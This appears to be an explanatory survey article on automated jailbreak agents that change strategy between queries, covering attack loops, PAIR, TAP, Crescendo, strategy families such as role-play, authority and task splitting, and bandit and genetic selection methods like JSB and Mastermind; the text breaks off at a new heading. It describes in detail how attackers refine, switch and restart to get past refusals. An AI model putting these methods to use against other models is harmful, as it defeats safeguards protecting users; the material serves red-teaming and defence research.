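# Jailbreak Agents That Change Strategy Between Queries: How They Choose, What It Gains Them, and What Black-Box Search Misses

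## Jailbreaks, black-box access and attacks that adapt

A jailbreak is a query, or a series of queries, that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to withhold. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also automated the work with jailbreak agents. A jailbreak agent is a language model that sends queries to another model and changes its approach based on the replies, until a reply contains the forbidden content or the agent reaches its query limit. These agents differ mainly in how they choose what to try next, and they usually have very little information to guide that choice because they receive only the other model's text replies.

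### Safety training and refusals

Language models learn from large collections of internet text, which contain a good deal of harmful material, so developers train the models a second time. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge which of a model's answers are better, and the training makes answers like those more likely. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that such training often gives a model a refusal mechanism, meaning that the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out.

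The jailbreak literature uses "alignment" in a narrow sense. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), it means keeping a model from generating harmful content, not the wider project of fitting AI systems to human values. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) also includes two layers outside the model's weights: the system prompt, which is a set of instructions the developer places before the user's text, and the guardrail, a filter that blocks undesired outputs.

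A model can respond to an unsafe request without refusing and still give an attacker nothing useful, so anyone counting jailbreaks has to look at what the reply contains. SC Media reported that OpenAI replaced refusal-based training with a method it calls "safe-completion" for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A year later, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better both at completing unsafe requests safely and at not refusing harmless ones.

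Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, describe a jailbreak as an attempt to narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it will do. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured both and found that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, so an attack can stop the refusals and still produce a poor answer.

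### Who takes part, and what the attacker sees

In an automated attack, an attacker model writes queries, a target model answers them, and a judge (another model or a classifier) scores whether each answer fulfils the harmful request. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), uses the same scheme but also allows the attacker to be a person, a fixed template, an optimiser or a team of agents.

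An in-loop judge scores replies during the attack, and the attacker uses those scores to decide what to do next. A final judge scores the results afterwards. Some studies use one model for both jobs. Li and colleagues also separate the judge from the monitor, the safety mechanism that a provider runs in a deployed system to catch attacks.

An attacker with black-box access uses the same kind of interface as an ordinary customer. It can send any text, read the reply and open a new conversation at any time. Through a programming interface it can also edit the conversation history, because the customer's software sends the earlier messages with each new query and can leave some out. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists what the attacker cannot see: the model's parameters, its logits (the raw scores from which it computes the probability of each next token, a token being a word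 or piece of a word), its hidden states, any safety classifiers around it, and the system prompt.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish white-box access, where the attacker can read the weights and compute gradients, from two black-box settings. In one, the attacker sees the target's scores for possible tokens as well as its finished text. In the other, which they call "generation only", the attacker sees only the finished text. Black-box access here always means the generation-only setting.

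An attacker with access to the target's gradients can calculate which change to a query would push the target towards compliance. With token probabilities, it can at least tell whether a failed query came close. An attacker that sees only text can do neither, and one of two identically worded refusals may have been much closer to compliance than the other. Its only score comes from a judge, which it has to supply itself and which scores the same text. Even so, such attacks have worked often enough for Mehrotra and colleagues to conclude that keeping a model's details secret, a common industry practice, does not prevent them.

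### The attack loop

Several groups have written the procedure down formally, and their versions agree on the core. Let *x* stand for the harmful request. Let *H*ₜ stand for the attacker's record after step *t*, with all queries, replies and scores so far, and *C*ₜ for the part of the exchange that the target model still has in its context. Step *t* then runs like this:

1. *q*ₜ ~ *A*(*x*, *H*ₜ₋₁). The attacker model *A* writes a query on the basis of the request and its record. The sign ~ means that the model samples its text, so the same record can yield a different query on another run.
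2. *r*ₜ ~ *M*(*q*ₜ, *C*ₜ₋₁). The target model *M* replies to the query, given whatever earlier exchange it has before it.
3. *s*ₜ = *J*(*x*, *r*ₜ). The judge *J* compares the reply with the request and returns a score, either a plain yes or no or a grade on a scale.
4. *a*ₜ = *D*(*H*ₜ, *s*ₜ). The control rule *D* picks an action: advance, retry, restart or stop.

The agent advances by sending the next query along the same path, retries by rewriting the query that just failed, and restarts by rolling the attack back to the first turn or another earlier point. The attack stops when the score reaches a threshold τ, which counts as success, or when the query budget runs out. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), for example, He, Wen and colleagues use a judge that gives a score between 0 and 1. The attack ends at the first turn whose score reaches the threshold or at a fixed maximum number of turns,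 which they set at five for the multi-turn methods they compared.

Real attacks implement these steps differently. Zhang and colleagues rewrote five published methods in a common form with steps like these. The control rule responds to refusals in three methods, to a measure of similarity in one, and to the judge's score in one. Three of the five draft all their queries before the target replies, and adapt only by repairing queries that fail. The other two write each query after reading the last reply. Li and colleagues add a step before the query, in which the attacker updates its strategy, meaning the general approach behind the wording.

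The simplest well-known case is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), introduced by Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. The attacker model writes a candidate query, the target replies, and the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict. If the verdict is yes, the attack stops. Otherwise, the query, reply and score are added to the attacker's record, and the attacker writes a new candidate with a short assessment of how it improves on the earlier ones. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these streams in parallel with at most three steps each, for a maximum of 90 queries per request, having found that many short streams generally worked well.

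### Two things called multi-turn

Most formal accounts use a single history for both sides. The notation above separates *H* from *C* because researchers use "multi-turn" for two arrangements that differ in whether the two sides share a history.

In the first arrangement, the attacker and the target hold one continuous conversation. The target has every earlier query and reply in its context, so *C*ₜ contains the same exchange as *H*ₜ, without the scores. Crescendo, the method of Russinovich and colleagues, depends on this because its later queries refer back to what the target has just written. It opens with a harmless general question and escalates in small steps.

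In the second arrangement, the attacker sends a series of fresh queries, and *C*ₜ is empty every time. PAIR works this way. Its attacker model keeps the full record, but the target "responds without context or history" (Chao et al.), so it processes the twentieth query as if it were the first.

The labels in the literature do not reliably reflect this difference. He and colleagues class PAIR as a single-turn attack because the target cannot see the attack's history. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) classes PAIR as multi-turn, treating each refinement as a step in an adversarial conversation. It classes TAP (Mehrotra and colleagues) as single-turn, although TAP extends PAIR and a single chain within it is roughly a run of PAIR. The single-turn label fits PAIR better, because the target does not take part in a conversation it never sees.

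In mixed cases, the attacker holds a real conversation with the target but removes the failures from it. When Russinovich and colleagues tested Crescendo by hand and a model rejected a question, they mostly edited the question and resubmitted it, which removed the refusal from the conversation. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this by design. It deletes unsuccessful exchanges from what the target sees, while the attacker keeps a compact note of what it tried and why it failed.

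Whether the target remembers earlier turns affects both how to explain a successful attack and how easily a provider can detect one. If an attack succeeds in a remembered conversation, the earlier turns may have made the target more likely to comply, or the attacker may simply have had more tries. With fresh queries, the target's earlier replies can't have influenced it. A provider that reads a whole conversation can in principle notice escalation within it, but fresh queries look unrelated unless the provider links them. The later sections mark which kind of attack each study used.

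### From refinement to agents that manage strategies

Before PAIR, the strongest automated attack was the gradient search of Zou and colleagues (July 2023), which needed the weights of the model it optimised against and, in the setting that Chao and colleagues used for comparison, about 256,000 queries per request. PAIR (October 2023) cut this to a few dozen queries and needed only text access. It succeeded on 88% of requests against the open model Vicuna and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. Successful attacks took an average of 10 queries on Vicuna and 24 on GPT-4. TAP (December 2023) replaced PAIR's single line of attempts with a tree. In each round the attacker model writes several variants, an evaluator discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, and the best-scoring survivors become the starting points of the next round. TAP reached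 90% on GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, while the best earlier method had reached 60% with 37.7. Crescendo (April 2024) moved the attack into a conversation that the target remembers, and Russinovich and colleagues reported that their automated version outperformed PAIR and three other methods by 29–61% on GPT-4. From 2024 to 2026, researchers turned to agents that manage strategies. AutoDAN-Turbo (2024) discovers strategies and reuses them. ActorBreaker, X-Teaming and PLAGUE, which *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) groups together, add planning, exploration or a division of labour among several agents. Other work trains the attacker model by supervised or reinforcement learning. Developers have long since replaced the models tested in the early papers, so those success rates don't directly measure how a model of late 2026 would fare.

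### The request sets, and why developers attack their own models

A single successful jailbreak demonstrates a vulnerability. As Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out, it does not establish how consistently the attack works across requests and models, or how much effort it takes. Researchers therefore run an attack over a fixed set of harmful requests and report the share on which it succeeds, the attack success rate. Judges disagree about what counts as a success, sometimes widely. Three sets of requests recur throughout the literature:

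- AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, has 500 harmful behaviours in the form of instructions, plus 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly. Souly and colleagues counted 520 instructions and found 24 that ask for much the same thing, and Nguyen and colleagues still used the set in October 2026, in a 50-request subset without the duplicates.
- HarmBench (2024) has 510 behaviours, 400 of them in text and 110 that combine text with an image. Studies often use only a part, such as the 159 text behaviours in the tests of Zhang and colleagues.
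- StrongREJECT (2024) has 313 requests in six categories that the major providers all prohibit, and comes with a grader that scores how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model refused.

Much of this work is defensive. Companies attack their own models before release, a practice known as red-teaming, to find and fix weaknesses. Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2024 that people alone could not do this at the necessary scale, because a model may meet too many situations to explore by hand.

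Automated attacks are not a sufficient test of a defence if they only replay old jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, criticise testing defences on a fixed list of known jailbreaks, which worked against some earlier model when they were published. When they tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defences, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of those defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. A low success rate for an attacker that never changes its approach is therefore weak evidence of safety, which is the main reason for defenders to care about attackers that adapt.

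Developers now use large amounts of computing power to search for jailbreaks automatically. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which are single attacks that work across many harmful requests. One Nvidia A100 chip would need about eighty years to do that much computing. The company also reproduces jailbreaks that others report, fixes the gaps and tests again. It retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest internal attackers.

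## What a strategy is and what it means to change one

A strategy is the general approach behind a query, such as a role-play frame or gradual escalation. The wording is whatever can vary while that approach stays the same. When a target model refuses, a jailbreak agent can reword its query or change its strategy. Researchers call both adapting, so a comparison between agents has to start by distinguishing the two.

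### Two formal accounts

Li and colleagues separate the two by giving the attacker two rules. With *x* for the harmful request and *H* for the attacker's record, as before, each step begins like this:

1. σₜ ~ μ(σₜ₋₁, *H*ₜ₋₁). The strategy update μ takes the previous strategy and the record, and returns the strategy σₜ for this step. It may return the same one.
2. *q*ₜ ~ π(*x*, *H*ₜ₋₁, σₜ). The query policy π writes a query that carries out that strategy.

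The full version adds a shared state that links parallel conversations. Both rules involve sampling, so one strategy can produce many different queries. The attacker is refining its query if the query changes while σ stays the same, and changing strategy if σ changes. An observer can't always identify the strategy from a single query, because the same harmless question could begin a gradual escalation or be one piece of a divided task.

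Zhang and colleagues divide an attack into five interchangeable modules. The strategy module gives high-level guidance before the first query, such as a framing, a persona or a sequence of topics. The generation module turns that guidance into queries, either all in advance ("offline") or one at a time as replies come in ("online"). The judge and the flow controller correspond to *J* and *D* in the attack loop. When the controller orders a retry, the refinement module repairs the failed query "while preserving the local attack intent". (The two papers share a symbol but not its meaning: π is the query policy for Li and colleagues and the strategy itself for Zhang and colleagues.)

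The accounts differ over when a strategy can change. Li and colleagues give σ a time index, so the attacker can change strategy at any step. Zhang and colleagues' equations give the strategy no time index, and an agent changes it mainly by starting again with another one. The agent in *X-Teaming* (2025) fits Li and colleagues' account better. It can extend its plan during a conversation, and its instructions allow it to modify its approach but not the phases it has already completed.

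Neither account specifies how different two approaches must be to count as two strategies, and comparing the texts of the queries doesn't settle it. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of attack prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, using 50 requests from AdvBench, two lists of strategies and two embedding models. Changing only the strategy lowered the average similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing only the request lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37. A program that compares raw embeddings would therefore mostly detect what the attacker is asking for, and would easily miss a change in how it asks. To label strategies, Song and colleagues used a judge model with a fixed list, which labels each turn separately and can find several strategies in one turn.

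Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDAN-Turbo*, define a strategy by its effect, as "the text information that, when added, leads to a higher jailbreak score". Their system compares pairs of logged attempts. If one scored higher, a model summarises the difference and stores the summary as a named strategy. This needs no predefined list, but the system can store a rewording that merely happened to work as a strategy. It can also store a difference that had no effect, since the target's replies vary from run to run and judges make mistakes.

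### The main families

Most strategies in the literature belong to a few broad families:

- **Persuasion** borrows techniques that people use on each other, including false promises and threats.
- **Role-play** gives the target a character or a fictional setting in which the forbidden content would seem to belong. The early "Do Anything Now" prompts, which users wrote by hand, worked this way.
- **Authority** presents the request as coming from, or approved by, someone with expertise or standing. It overlaps with persuasion, and some lists treat it as a form of it.
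- **Splitting a task** divides the request into parts that look harmless separately. The attacker, or sometimes the target itself, then puts the answers together.
- **Gradual escalation** is the approach of Crescendo, which moves towards the request in small steps.

Many lists also include obfuscation, which disguises the text of the request with, for example, a cipher or a language that is rare in the training data. Role-play and authority can fit into a single query, while escalation depends on the order of several queries and on a target that retains the earlier ones. An attacker can therefore combine strategies, for example by escalating within a role-play. This is one reason to allow several labels per turn, as Song and colleagues do.

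Researchers disagree widely about how finely to divide these families. The agent in *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) has four alternative approaches: role-play, obfuscation, authority and splitting. The agent in *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with six. Liu and colleagues describe one earlier method with eight and another with 40 persuasion schemes alone, and *DARWIN* (2026) reports a pool of 200. An agent that moves between two of the 40 persuasion schemes has changed strategy by that list but stayed within one family by the list above. The number of strategies an agent uses therefore means little without the list used to count them.

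### Four kinds of change

An agent can change an attack in four ways, which run roughly from the smallest change to the largest:

| Change | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | The strategy and the attacker's record | The wording of the last query |
| Strategy switch | The request and usually the attacker's record | The current strategy, in favour of another existing one |
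| Strategy mutation | Parts of one or more existing strategies | The parts it replaces |
| Restart | The exchange up to an earlier point, and sometimes the strategy | Everything the target saw after that point |

Refinement and switching require different kinds of memory. Chen and colleagues built their agent, GALA, on this difference. After a successful attempt, GALA updates its stored knowledge of strategies and applies it to later requests of any kind. After a failed attempt, it generates suggestions for improving the wording and uses them only when it retries the same request. The reasoning is that a good strategy often carries over to other requests, while a wording improvement may help only with the request it came from.

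An agent can change strategy without losing the record of its earlier attempts. In Tan and colleagues' agent, the attacker model keeps its conversation history when it switches, so its earlier failures remain in its context when it writes under the new strategy.

**Strategy mutation** creates a strategy that was not in the library. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this for attacks stored as executable programs. Revision keeps a program's central mechanism and changes the components that seem to have caused its failures. Combination merges two programs so that a mechanism from one changes how the other operates, rather than just running them in sequence. Discovery creates a program with no particular parent, so it is strictly invention rather than mutation, although the agent can consult existing programs and the record of past failures.

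Papers use the word "mutation" for different operations. *DARWIN*, a separate system from RedDarwin, applies mutation and crossover to whole strategies and adds the results to its pool only if they pass a test against a small model. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025), mutating a prompt means rewriting, lengthening or shortening it, which is closer to refinement. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses "mutator" both for refinements such as paraphrase and translation and for strategies such as fictional framing and role-based prompts.

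Combining two strategies can also fail to produce a new one. Bugnot and colleagues tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 mutators and checked whether both transformations survived in the final prompt, which they call completeness. If the second transformation erases the first, the attacker has effectively used only one. Most pairs did no better than their individual mutators, in some cases because the mutators interfered with each other or were structurally incompatible.

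**Restarts** vary in how much of the conversation they discard. The smallest restart removes only the refused question, as Russinovich and colleagues did when they tested Crescendo by hand. Their automated version, Crescendomation, does the same, with a limit of ten rephrasings. It also runs each task several times, starting each run with the attacker's and target's histories empty, so the attacker carries nothing over.

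Tan and colleagues use a third version, which they call reseeding. Their agent runs several lines of attack in parallel. When one line has tried every strategy and is still stuck, it restarts from the attacker's history at the best-scoring point any line has reached, then clears its list of tried strategies and picks a new one. Reseeding therefore changes both the starting point and the strategy. A fresh run of Crescendomation changes only the starting point, so a restart can discard the most material of the four and still keep the same strategy.

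### Three grades of control

An attack can change strategy without reacting to anything. Li and colleagues sort attacks that manage their strategy into three grades by how the update rule μ works.

In the lowest grade, μ follows a **fixed schedule**. A person decides the whole sequence in advance, usually so that the queries become more direct. This is easy to run and reproduce. The strategy may change from turn to turn, but the changes don't depend on the target's replies, so the attack cannot revise its plan if the target resists at the third step.

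In the middle grade, which uses **optimisation from feedback**, the attacker tries candidate strategies, receives a score for each result and favours the ones that score well. Some methods recombine the best candidates over many generations, as in evolution. Others treat the choice as a bandit problem, in which a program divides its attempts between the option that has worked best so far and options it has hardly tried. Both kinds of method use the target's reply mainly to get a score.

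In the highest grade, μ is **an agent that reasons about failures**. A language model reads the reply, infers why the attempt failed and revises the strategy in ordinary language. The model can use details that a score leaves out, such as which part of the request the target refused. Li and colleagues also put human testers in this grade.

They built three versions of one agent, *X-Teaming*, one for each grade. The first follows a single plan. The second uses a bandit rule to choose from a pool of plans, usually picking the one with the best scores and occasionally a random one. In the third, an attacker model reasons over the full history and then chooses from the pool. Success rose with each grade on all four targets, although the step from the first version to the second added a pool of plans as well as a way of choosing among them.

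### Borderline cases

Papers disagree on whether Crescendo is adaptive. It always escalates gradually, but it writes each question after reading the target's last reply. Russinovich and colleagues say it works "in an adaptive manner". Zhang and colleagues class it as a fixed strategy with online generation. Chen and colleagues likewise credit it with adapting to context but not with selecting tactics. Li and colleagues, however, place it in their middle grade, among methods that optimise strategy from feedback.

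The disagreement is about what belongs in σ. Li and colleagues include decisions about how to escalate along a route, so by their definition a method that adjusts its escalation to the replies is updating its strategy. On the definition used here, σ holds only the general approach, so Crescendo adapts its queries without changing its strategy.

**Is rephrasing after a refusal a change of strategy?** Zhang and colleagues define it as refinement, not a change of strategy. Li and colleagues use repeated minor rephrasing as a comparison condition, "Persistence", to represent an attacker that keeps trying without organising its attempts. Under the definition of Liu and colleagues, however, a rephrasing that raises the score can qualify as a strategy. Refinement can also count as a change of strategy in the notation of Tan and colleagues. Their library contains two further entries for making the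 next answer more specific or more complete. The agent sets its strategy variable to one of these when it refines a promising attempt, so a log of that variable would record a strategy change.

Rephrasing a prompt is refinement if it keeps the same approach, but many agents don't check whether it does. PAIR, for example, has no separate strategy variable, so its attacker model can change the approach along with the wording. A paper can therefore describe its method as pure refinement even though some of the rewrites switched strategies.

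Papers differ on whether a new persona under the same plan is a new strategy. Song and colleagues count persona, framing and output format as content, so for them the strategy has not changed. Zhang and colleagues give varied personas as an example of generating strategies dynamically. *Obscure but Effective* (2026) defines a strategy as a combination of choices along eight dimensions, including role identity and expression style, so changing even the style produces a new strategy. *X-Teaming* does the opposite, letting the agent revise its plan but keeping its persona fixed.

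A new persona counts as a change of strategy only if it changes the kind of appeal. Replacing one fictional character with another refines a role-play strategy. If the new persona is a supposed expert whose standing is meant to justify the request, the attack has switched from role-play to authority.

What a method adapts affects how its results should be interpreted. Zhang and colleagues class ActorBreaker and Crescendo as opposites. ActorBreaker generates its strategies dynamically but drafts its queries before the conversation starts, apart from repairs, while Crescendo follows a fixed strategy but writes its queries as the conversation unfolds. Both could fairly be described as having an "adaptive strategy". If ActorBreaker does well, it is probably because it tries varied approaches, and a developer could test for much of that weakness with a large stored set of attacks. If Crescendo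 does well, it may be because it responds to what the target has just written. A stored set cannot reproduce those responses because, as Russinovich and colleagues point out, later turns depend on the particular model's replies.

It can also be unclear when a strategy changes. Two reviewers independently classified 45 multi-turn methods for Li and colleagues and disagreed on five, mainly over whether a strategy update happened during the attack or in preparation for it, and whether parallel branches were really coordinated. An attacker can vary its strategies without adapting to the target. The attacker that Song and colleagues trained uses many strategies across its attacks, but it writes all the turns of a conversation at once from the request alone, so the target's replies cannot change what it sends next.

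## Choosing the next strategy by rule or by search

In some agents, a program chooses the next strategy by applying a rule or a search algorithm to the judge's score. The attacker model then only has to write a query that uses that strategy. Anyone who knows the rule or algorithm can work out what the agent will do after a given reply and which replies will mislead it.

### The Jev-Guided Strategy Bandit

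One of the simplest of these agents is the Jev-Guided Strategy Bandit (JSB), which Tan and colleagues published in October 2026. Its in-loop judge, Jev, is a model that answers set questions with probabilities instead of a written verdict. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on ten kinds of alignment failure, including jailbreaks, and it reached a median AUROC of 0.886 with a single generic question. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen acceptable response, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The result is good, but the test sets were fixed, and replies that an attacker is shaping to score well may be harder to rank.

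JSB asks Jev four questions about every reply in a single call. The first sorts the reply into one of seven categories, among them outright refusal, an answer to some harmless reading of the request, compliance, and a mixture of refusal and compliance. The other three grade the reply's relevance, specificity and completeness from 0 to 1. With *E* for engagement and *S* for specificity, the score *m* is:

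*E* = *P*(comply) + *P*(mixed)

*m* = *E* × *S*

The product is close to zero if either factor is, so a detailed answer to a harmless question and a compliant but empty reply both score badly. The search stops when *m* reaches 0.7, which requires both factors to be at least 0.7 because neither can exceed 1.

JSB runs six lines of attack in parallel, which Tan and colleagues call threads. Each has its own attacker history and its own current strategy. The library holds only six entries: the four approaches described earlier (role-play, obfuscation, authority and splitting) and the two that ask for a more specific or a more complete answer. The threads start by cycling through the four approaches, so two of the approaches get two threads each. After each reply, JSB compares *m* with *b*, the thread's best earlier score. It also checks whether the target engaged, which means that *E* is above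 0.5 and that the likeliest category is compliance or the mixture. Three rules follow:

- Refine if *m* is above *b* and the target engaged. The next query aims at whichever is weaker, specificity or completeness.
- Switch if *m* is no higher than *b*, or if the target did not engage. The thread takes an entry it has not tried yet.
- Reseed from the best-scoring point in any thread if this one has tried every entry and is still stuck.

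Like PAIR, JSB sends each query on its own, and only the attacker model has the history.

Here is how one thread might run, with invented scores:

| Reply | Engagement | Specificity | Score | Best before | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Refine |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Switch |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.40 | Switch |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.40 | Stop |

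The first reply beats the thread's earlier best of 0.30 and the target engaged, so the agent keeps its strategy. If completeness was 0.6, specificity is the weaker of the two, and the agent writes the next query to improve it. Engagement then falls to 0.2, so the agent switches strategies. The new strategy's first query scores a fairly good 0.36, but the agent drops the strategy because *b*, the thread's best score, carries over when the strategy changes. A new strategy's first query therefore has to beat the best score that an earlier strategy reached after refinement, or the agent switches again.

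The main experiments make little use of these rules. Tan and colleagues let the search run for up to 90 queries but base their main comparison on the first ten. If the six threads take turns, six of those ten are opening queries, and only four follow a decision to refine or switch. Reseeding can't happen, because a thread would first have to work through all six entries. JSB beat the three methods it was compared with at ten queries, but much of its advantage may come from its varied openings and its judge.

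### Is it a bandit?

The name refers to the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in statistics in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payoffs and learns about a machine only by playing it. An algorithm for this problem estimates each option's payoff and balances trying options it knows little about against using the one that looks best so far. The usual measure of its performance is regret. *Red-Bandit* (2025) defines regret after *T* rounds as *T* times the best option's average reward, minus the algorithm's expected total reward. In that system, each option is a small add-on to the attacker model, trained for one style of attack, and the reward comes from a model that scores the safety of the target's reply.

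Thompson sampling is one algorithm of this kind. For each option, it keeps a probability distribution over the option's true success rate, usually Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures). In every round it draws one number from each distribution and plays the option with the highest draw. Suppose strategy A has worked 3 times in 10 and strategy B is untried. A has the distribution Beta(4, 8), with a mean of one third, and B has Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate as equally likely. B's draw beats A's with probability 2/3, so the algorithm will probably try B next. If B fails twice, its distribution becomes Beta(1, 3), with a mean of one quarter, and A becomes the likelier choice. The algorithm still tries B sometimes, because two failures are only weak evidence that B is worse.

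JSB, by contrast, does not estimate how well role-play or authority works. It keeps only the best score for each thread and a list of the strategies that thread has tried. When it switches, it picks an untried strategy, however likely that strategy is to work. It carries nothing over to the next harmful request, so if role-play fails on a hundred requests in a row, JSB will still open with it on the next one. The rule is a version of what game theorists call "win-stay, lose-shift", which means repeating what worked and otherwise changing.

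A true bandit algorithm could hardly have learned much within one of JSB's requests, because ten queries over four approaches give only two or three observations of each, and the search ends at the first success. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) uses far more data. It treats 70 known jailbreaks as the options and uses bandit algorithms to learn which ones work on a given target, with a reward of 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The algorithms learn across requests, with 9,036 for exploration and 1,239 for the final test, all single-turn. Without the exploration phase, the algorithms that see only the chosen option's result were significantly less successful.

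Early results can also mislead. On one target, Shukla and colleagues found an ordering of the requests that led a simpler attacker to choose a poor jailbreak. This attacker tries every jailbreak on the first 129 or so requests, then uses only the most successful one. Its choice succeeded on 5.1% of the test requests, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2% with the same ordering. JSB abandons a strategy on far less evidence, often a single reply.

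"Bandit" is therefore a loose description of JSB. The agent sees a result only for the option it tried, as in a bandit problem, but its method is not a bandit method.

A closer match is MemoAttack, which uses Thompson sampling and comes from *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). At each step, a controller first decides whether to reuse a stored strategy, mutate one or invent one. For every strategy in the resulting pool, it then draws one number for the chance of making progress and another for the chance of completing the jailbreak, and adds them with fixed weights. The two estimates are separate because some strategies get past a refusal but rarely produce the harmful content, while others help only once the target has begun to comply. The controller also adds a bonus based on the current state of the attack, including how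 well the strategy fits that state and whether the agent has just used the strategy. It passes the few strategies with the highest scores to the attacker model.

MemoAttack keeps its estimates from one request to the next. In a run of 400 requests, the average number of search attempts over the latest 50 requests fell overall from 19.74 to 10.92 as the memory grew. The estimates depend on crediting the right strategies, and the controller relies on the attacker model to report which ones it used. If the attacker model misreported its strategy, the error would enter the record unnoticed.

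Ma and colleagues use the same kind of sampling in RedDarwin to decide which two attack programs to combine. They base their estimate for each program on the success of its offspring, not its own. A mediocre attack can contain a mechanism that works well inside other attacks, and a rule based only on each program's own record would never pick that attack.

### Mastermind and genetic search

*Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, He and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Mastermind, which searches over combinations of strategies. Unlike JSB, Mastermind attacks through conversations in which earlier turns stay in the target's context.

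It first builds a library of strategies. A planner model plans attacks on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, for 200 practice requests, starting with no strategies. When an attempt fails, the planner reads the transcript and revises its plan. When one succeeds, another model, the distiller, stores the general approach as a short text, without the details of the conversation. This produces many near-duplicates, so the distiller groups similar strategies and merges each group, repeating until the number of strategies stabilizes.

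Against a new target, Mastermind represents each attack as a string of zeros and ones, with one position per strategy in the library and a 1 for each strategy the attack uses. For its starting population, it retrieves the combinations that worked on similar practice requests. It tries each combination in a conversation of up to ten turns. The planner turns the chosen strategies into a step-by-step plan, and a second model writes the queries. A judge scores every reply from 1 to 10, and the highest score in the conversation becomes the combination's fitness.

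A genetic algorithm uses these fitness values to produce the next round of combinations, in three steps:

1. Selection picks the parents. Mastermind uses tournaments, in which a few combinations compete and the one with the highest fitness wins. Weaker combinations can still become parents if they meet weak opponents.
2. Crossover mixes two parents. For each position, the offspring takes its value from one parent or the other with equal probability.
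3. Mutation flips each position with a small fixed probability, which adds a strategy or removes one.

Suppose a library has six strategies, and one parent uses strategies 1, 2 and 5 while the other uses 2 and 3. Their offspring always uses strategy 2, never uses 4 or 6, and uses each of the others with probability one half, so there are eight equally likely combinations. Only mutation can add strategy 4 or 6.

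When an attack uses only a few strategies from a large library, flipping every position with the same probability adds strategies more often than it removes them. If an attack uses 3 strategies out of 50, a flip would add a strategy at 47 positions and remove one at 3, so additions outnumber removals by almost 16 to 1 on average. Attacks will tend to accumulate strategies unless those with too many score badly enough for selection to remove them.

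Genetic search was already common in jailbreak research, but most of it worked on text. *Open Sesame! Universal Black Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (2023) used a standard genetic algorithm with black-box access. In *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026), each individual is a string of tokens appended to a request. Crossover cuts two strings at the same point and swaps the ends, and mutation replaces a token at random. Both operations ignore meaning, so the offspring may well be gibberish.

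When the same operations are applied to strategies, the planner can still turn the result into coherent queries. This matters most in a conversation, where changing the first query leads to a different reply, and the queries prepared for later turns may no longer make sense. Li, He and colleagues consider word-level mutation computationally intractable in conversations. Mastermind changes only the list of strategies, so it can write each query as the conversation develops.

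Each fitness value requires an entire conversation. A population of 20 over five generations would take 100 conversations and up to 1,000 turns, not counting the queries that Mastermind rewrites after a refusal. Fitness also depends partly on the planner, since the string records which strategies to use but not their order or how to connect them, so a good combination gets a low score if the plan is clumsy.

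Mastermind refines queries within a conversation and changes its combination of strategies only between conversations. A controller model compares each reply with the result expected in the plan, then moves to the next step, has the same query rewritten, or stops after too many rewrites. The rewritten query replaces the failed exchange in the history. Mastermind's "mutation" turns existing strategies on and off, so by the definitions used here it adds no new building blocks, which come from the distiller instead.

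It is unclear how much the genetic search itself contributes. *When LLM Meets DRL* (2024) criticises earlier genetic attacks for choosing mutations at random, which wastes queries on unpromising parts of the search space. The objection also applies to Mastermind, because the judge's score affects which combinations become parents but not which positions flip. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* found that a text-level search progressed faster with both crossover and mutation than with either alone, and slowest with crossover alone. Li, He and colleagues ran no such comparison for strategies. Their ablation adds the retrieved library and the search over it together, so the improvement they report could come largely from good starting points.

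### Branching through conversations

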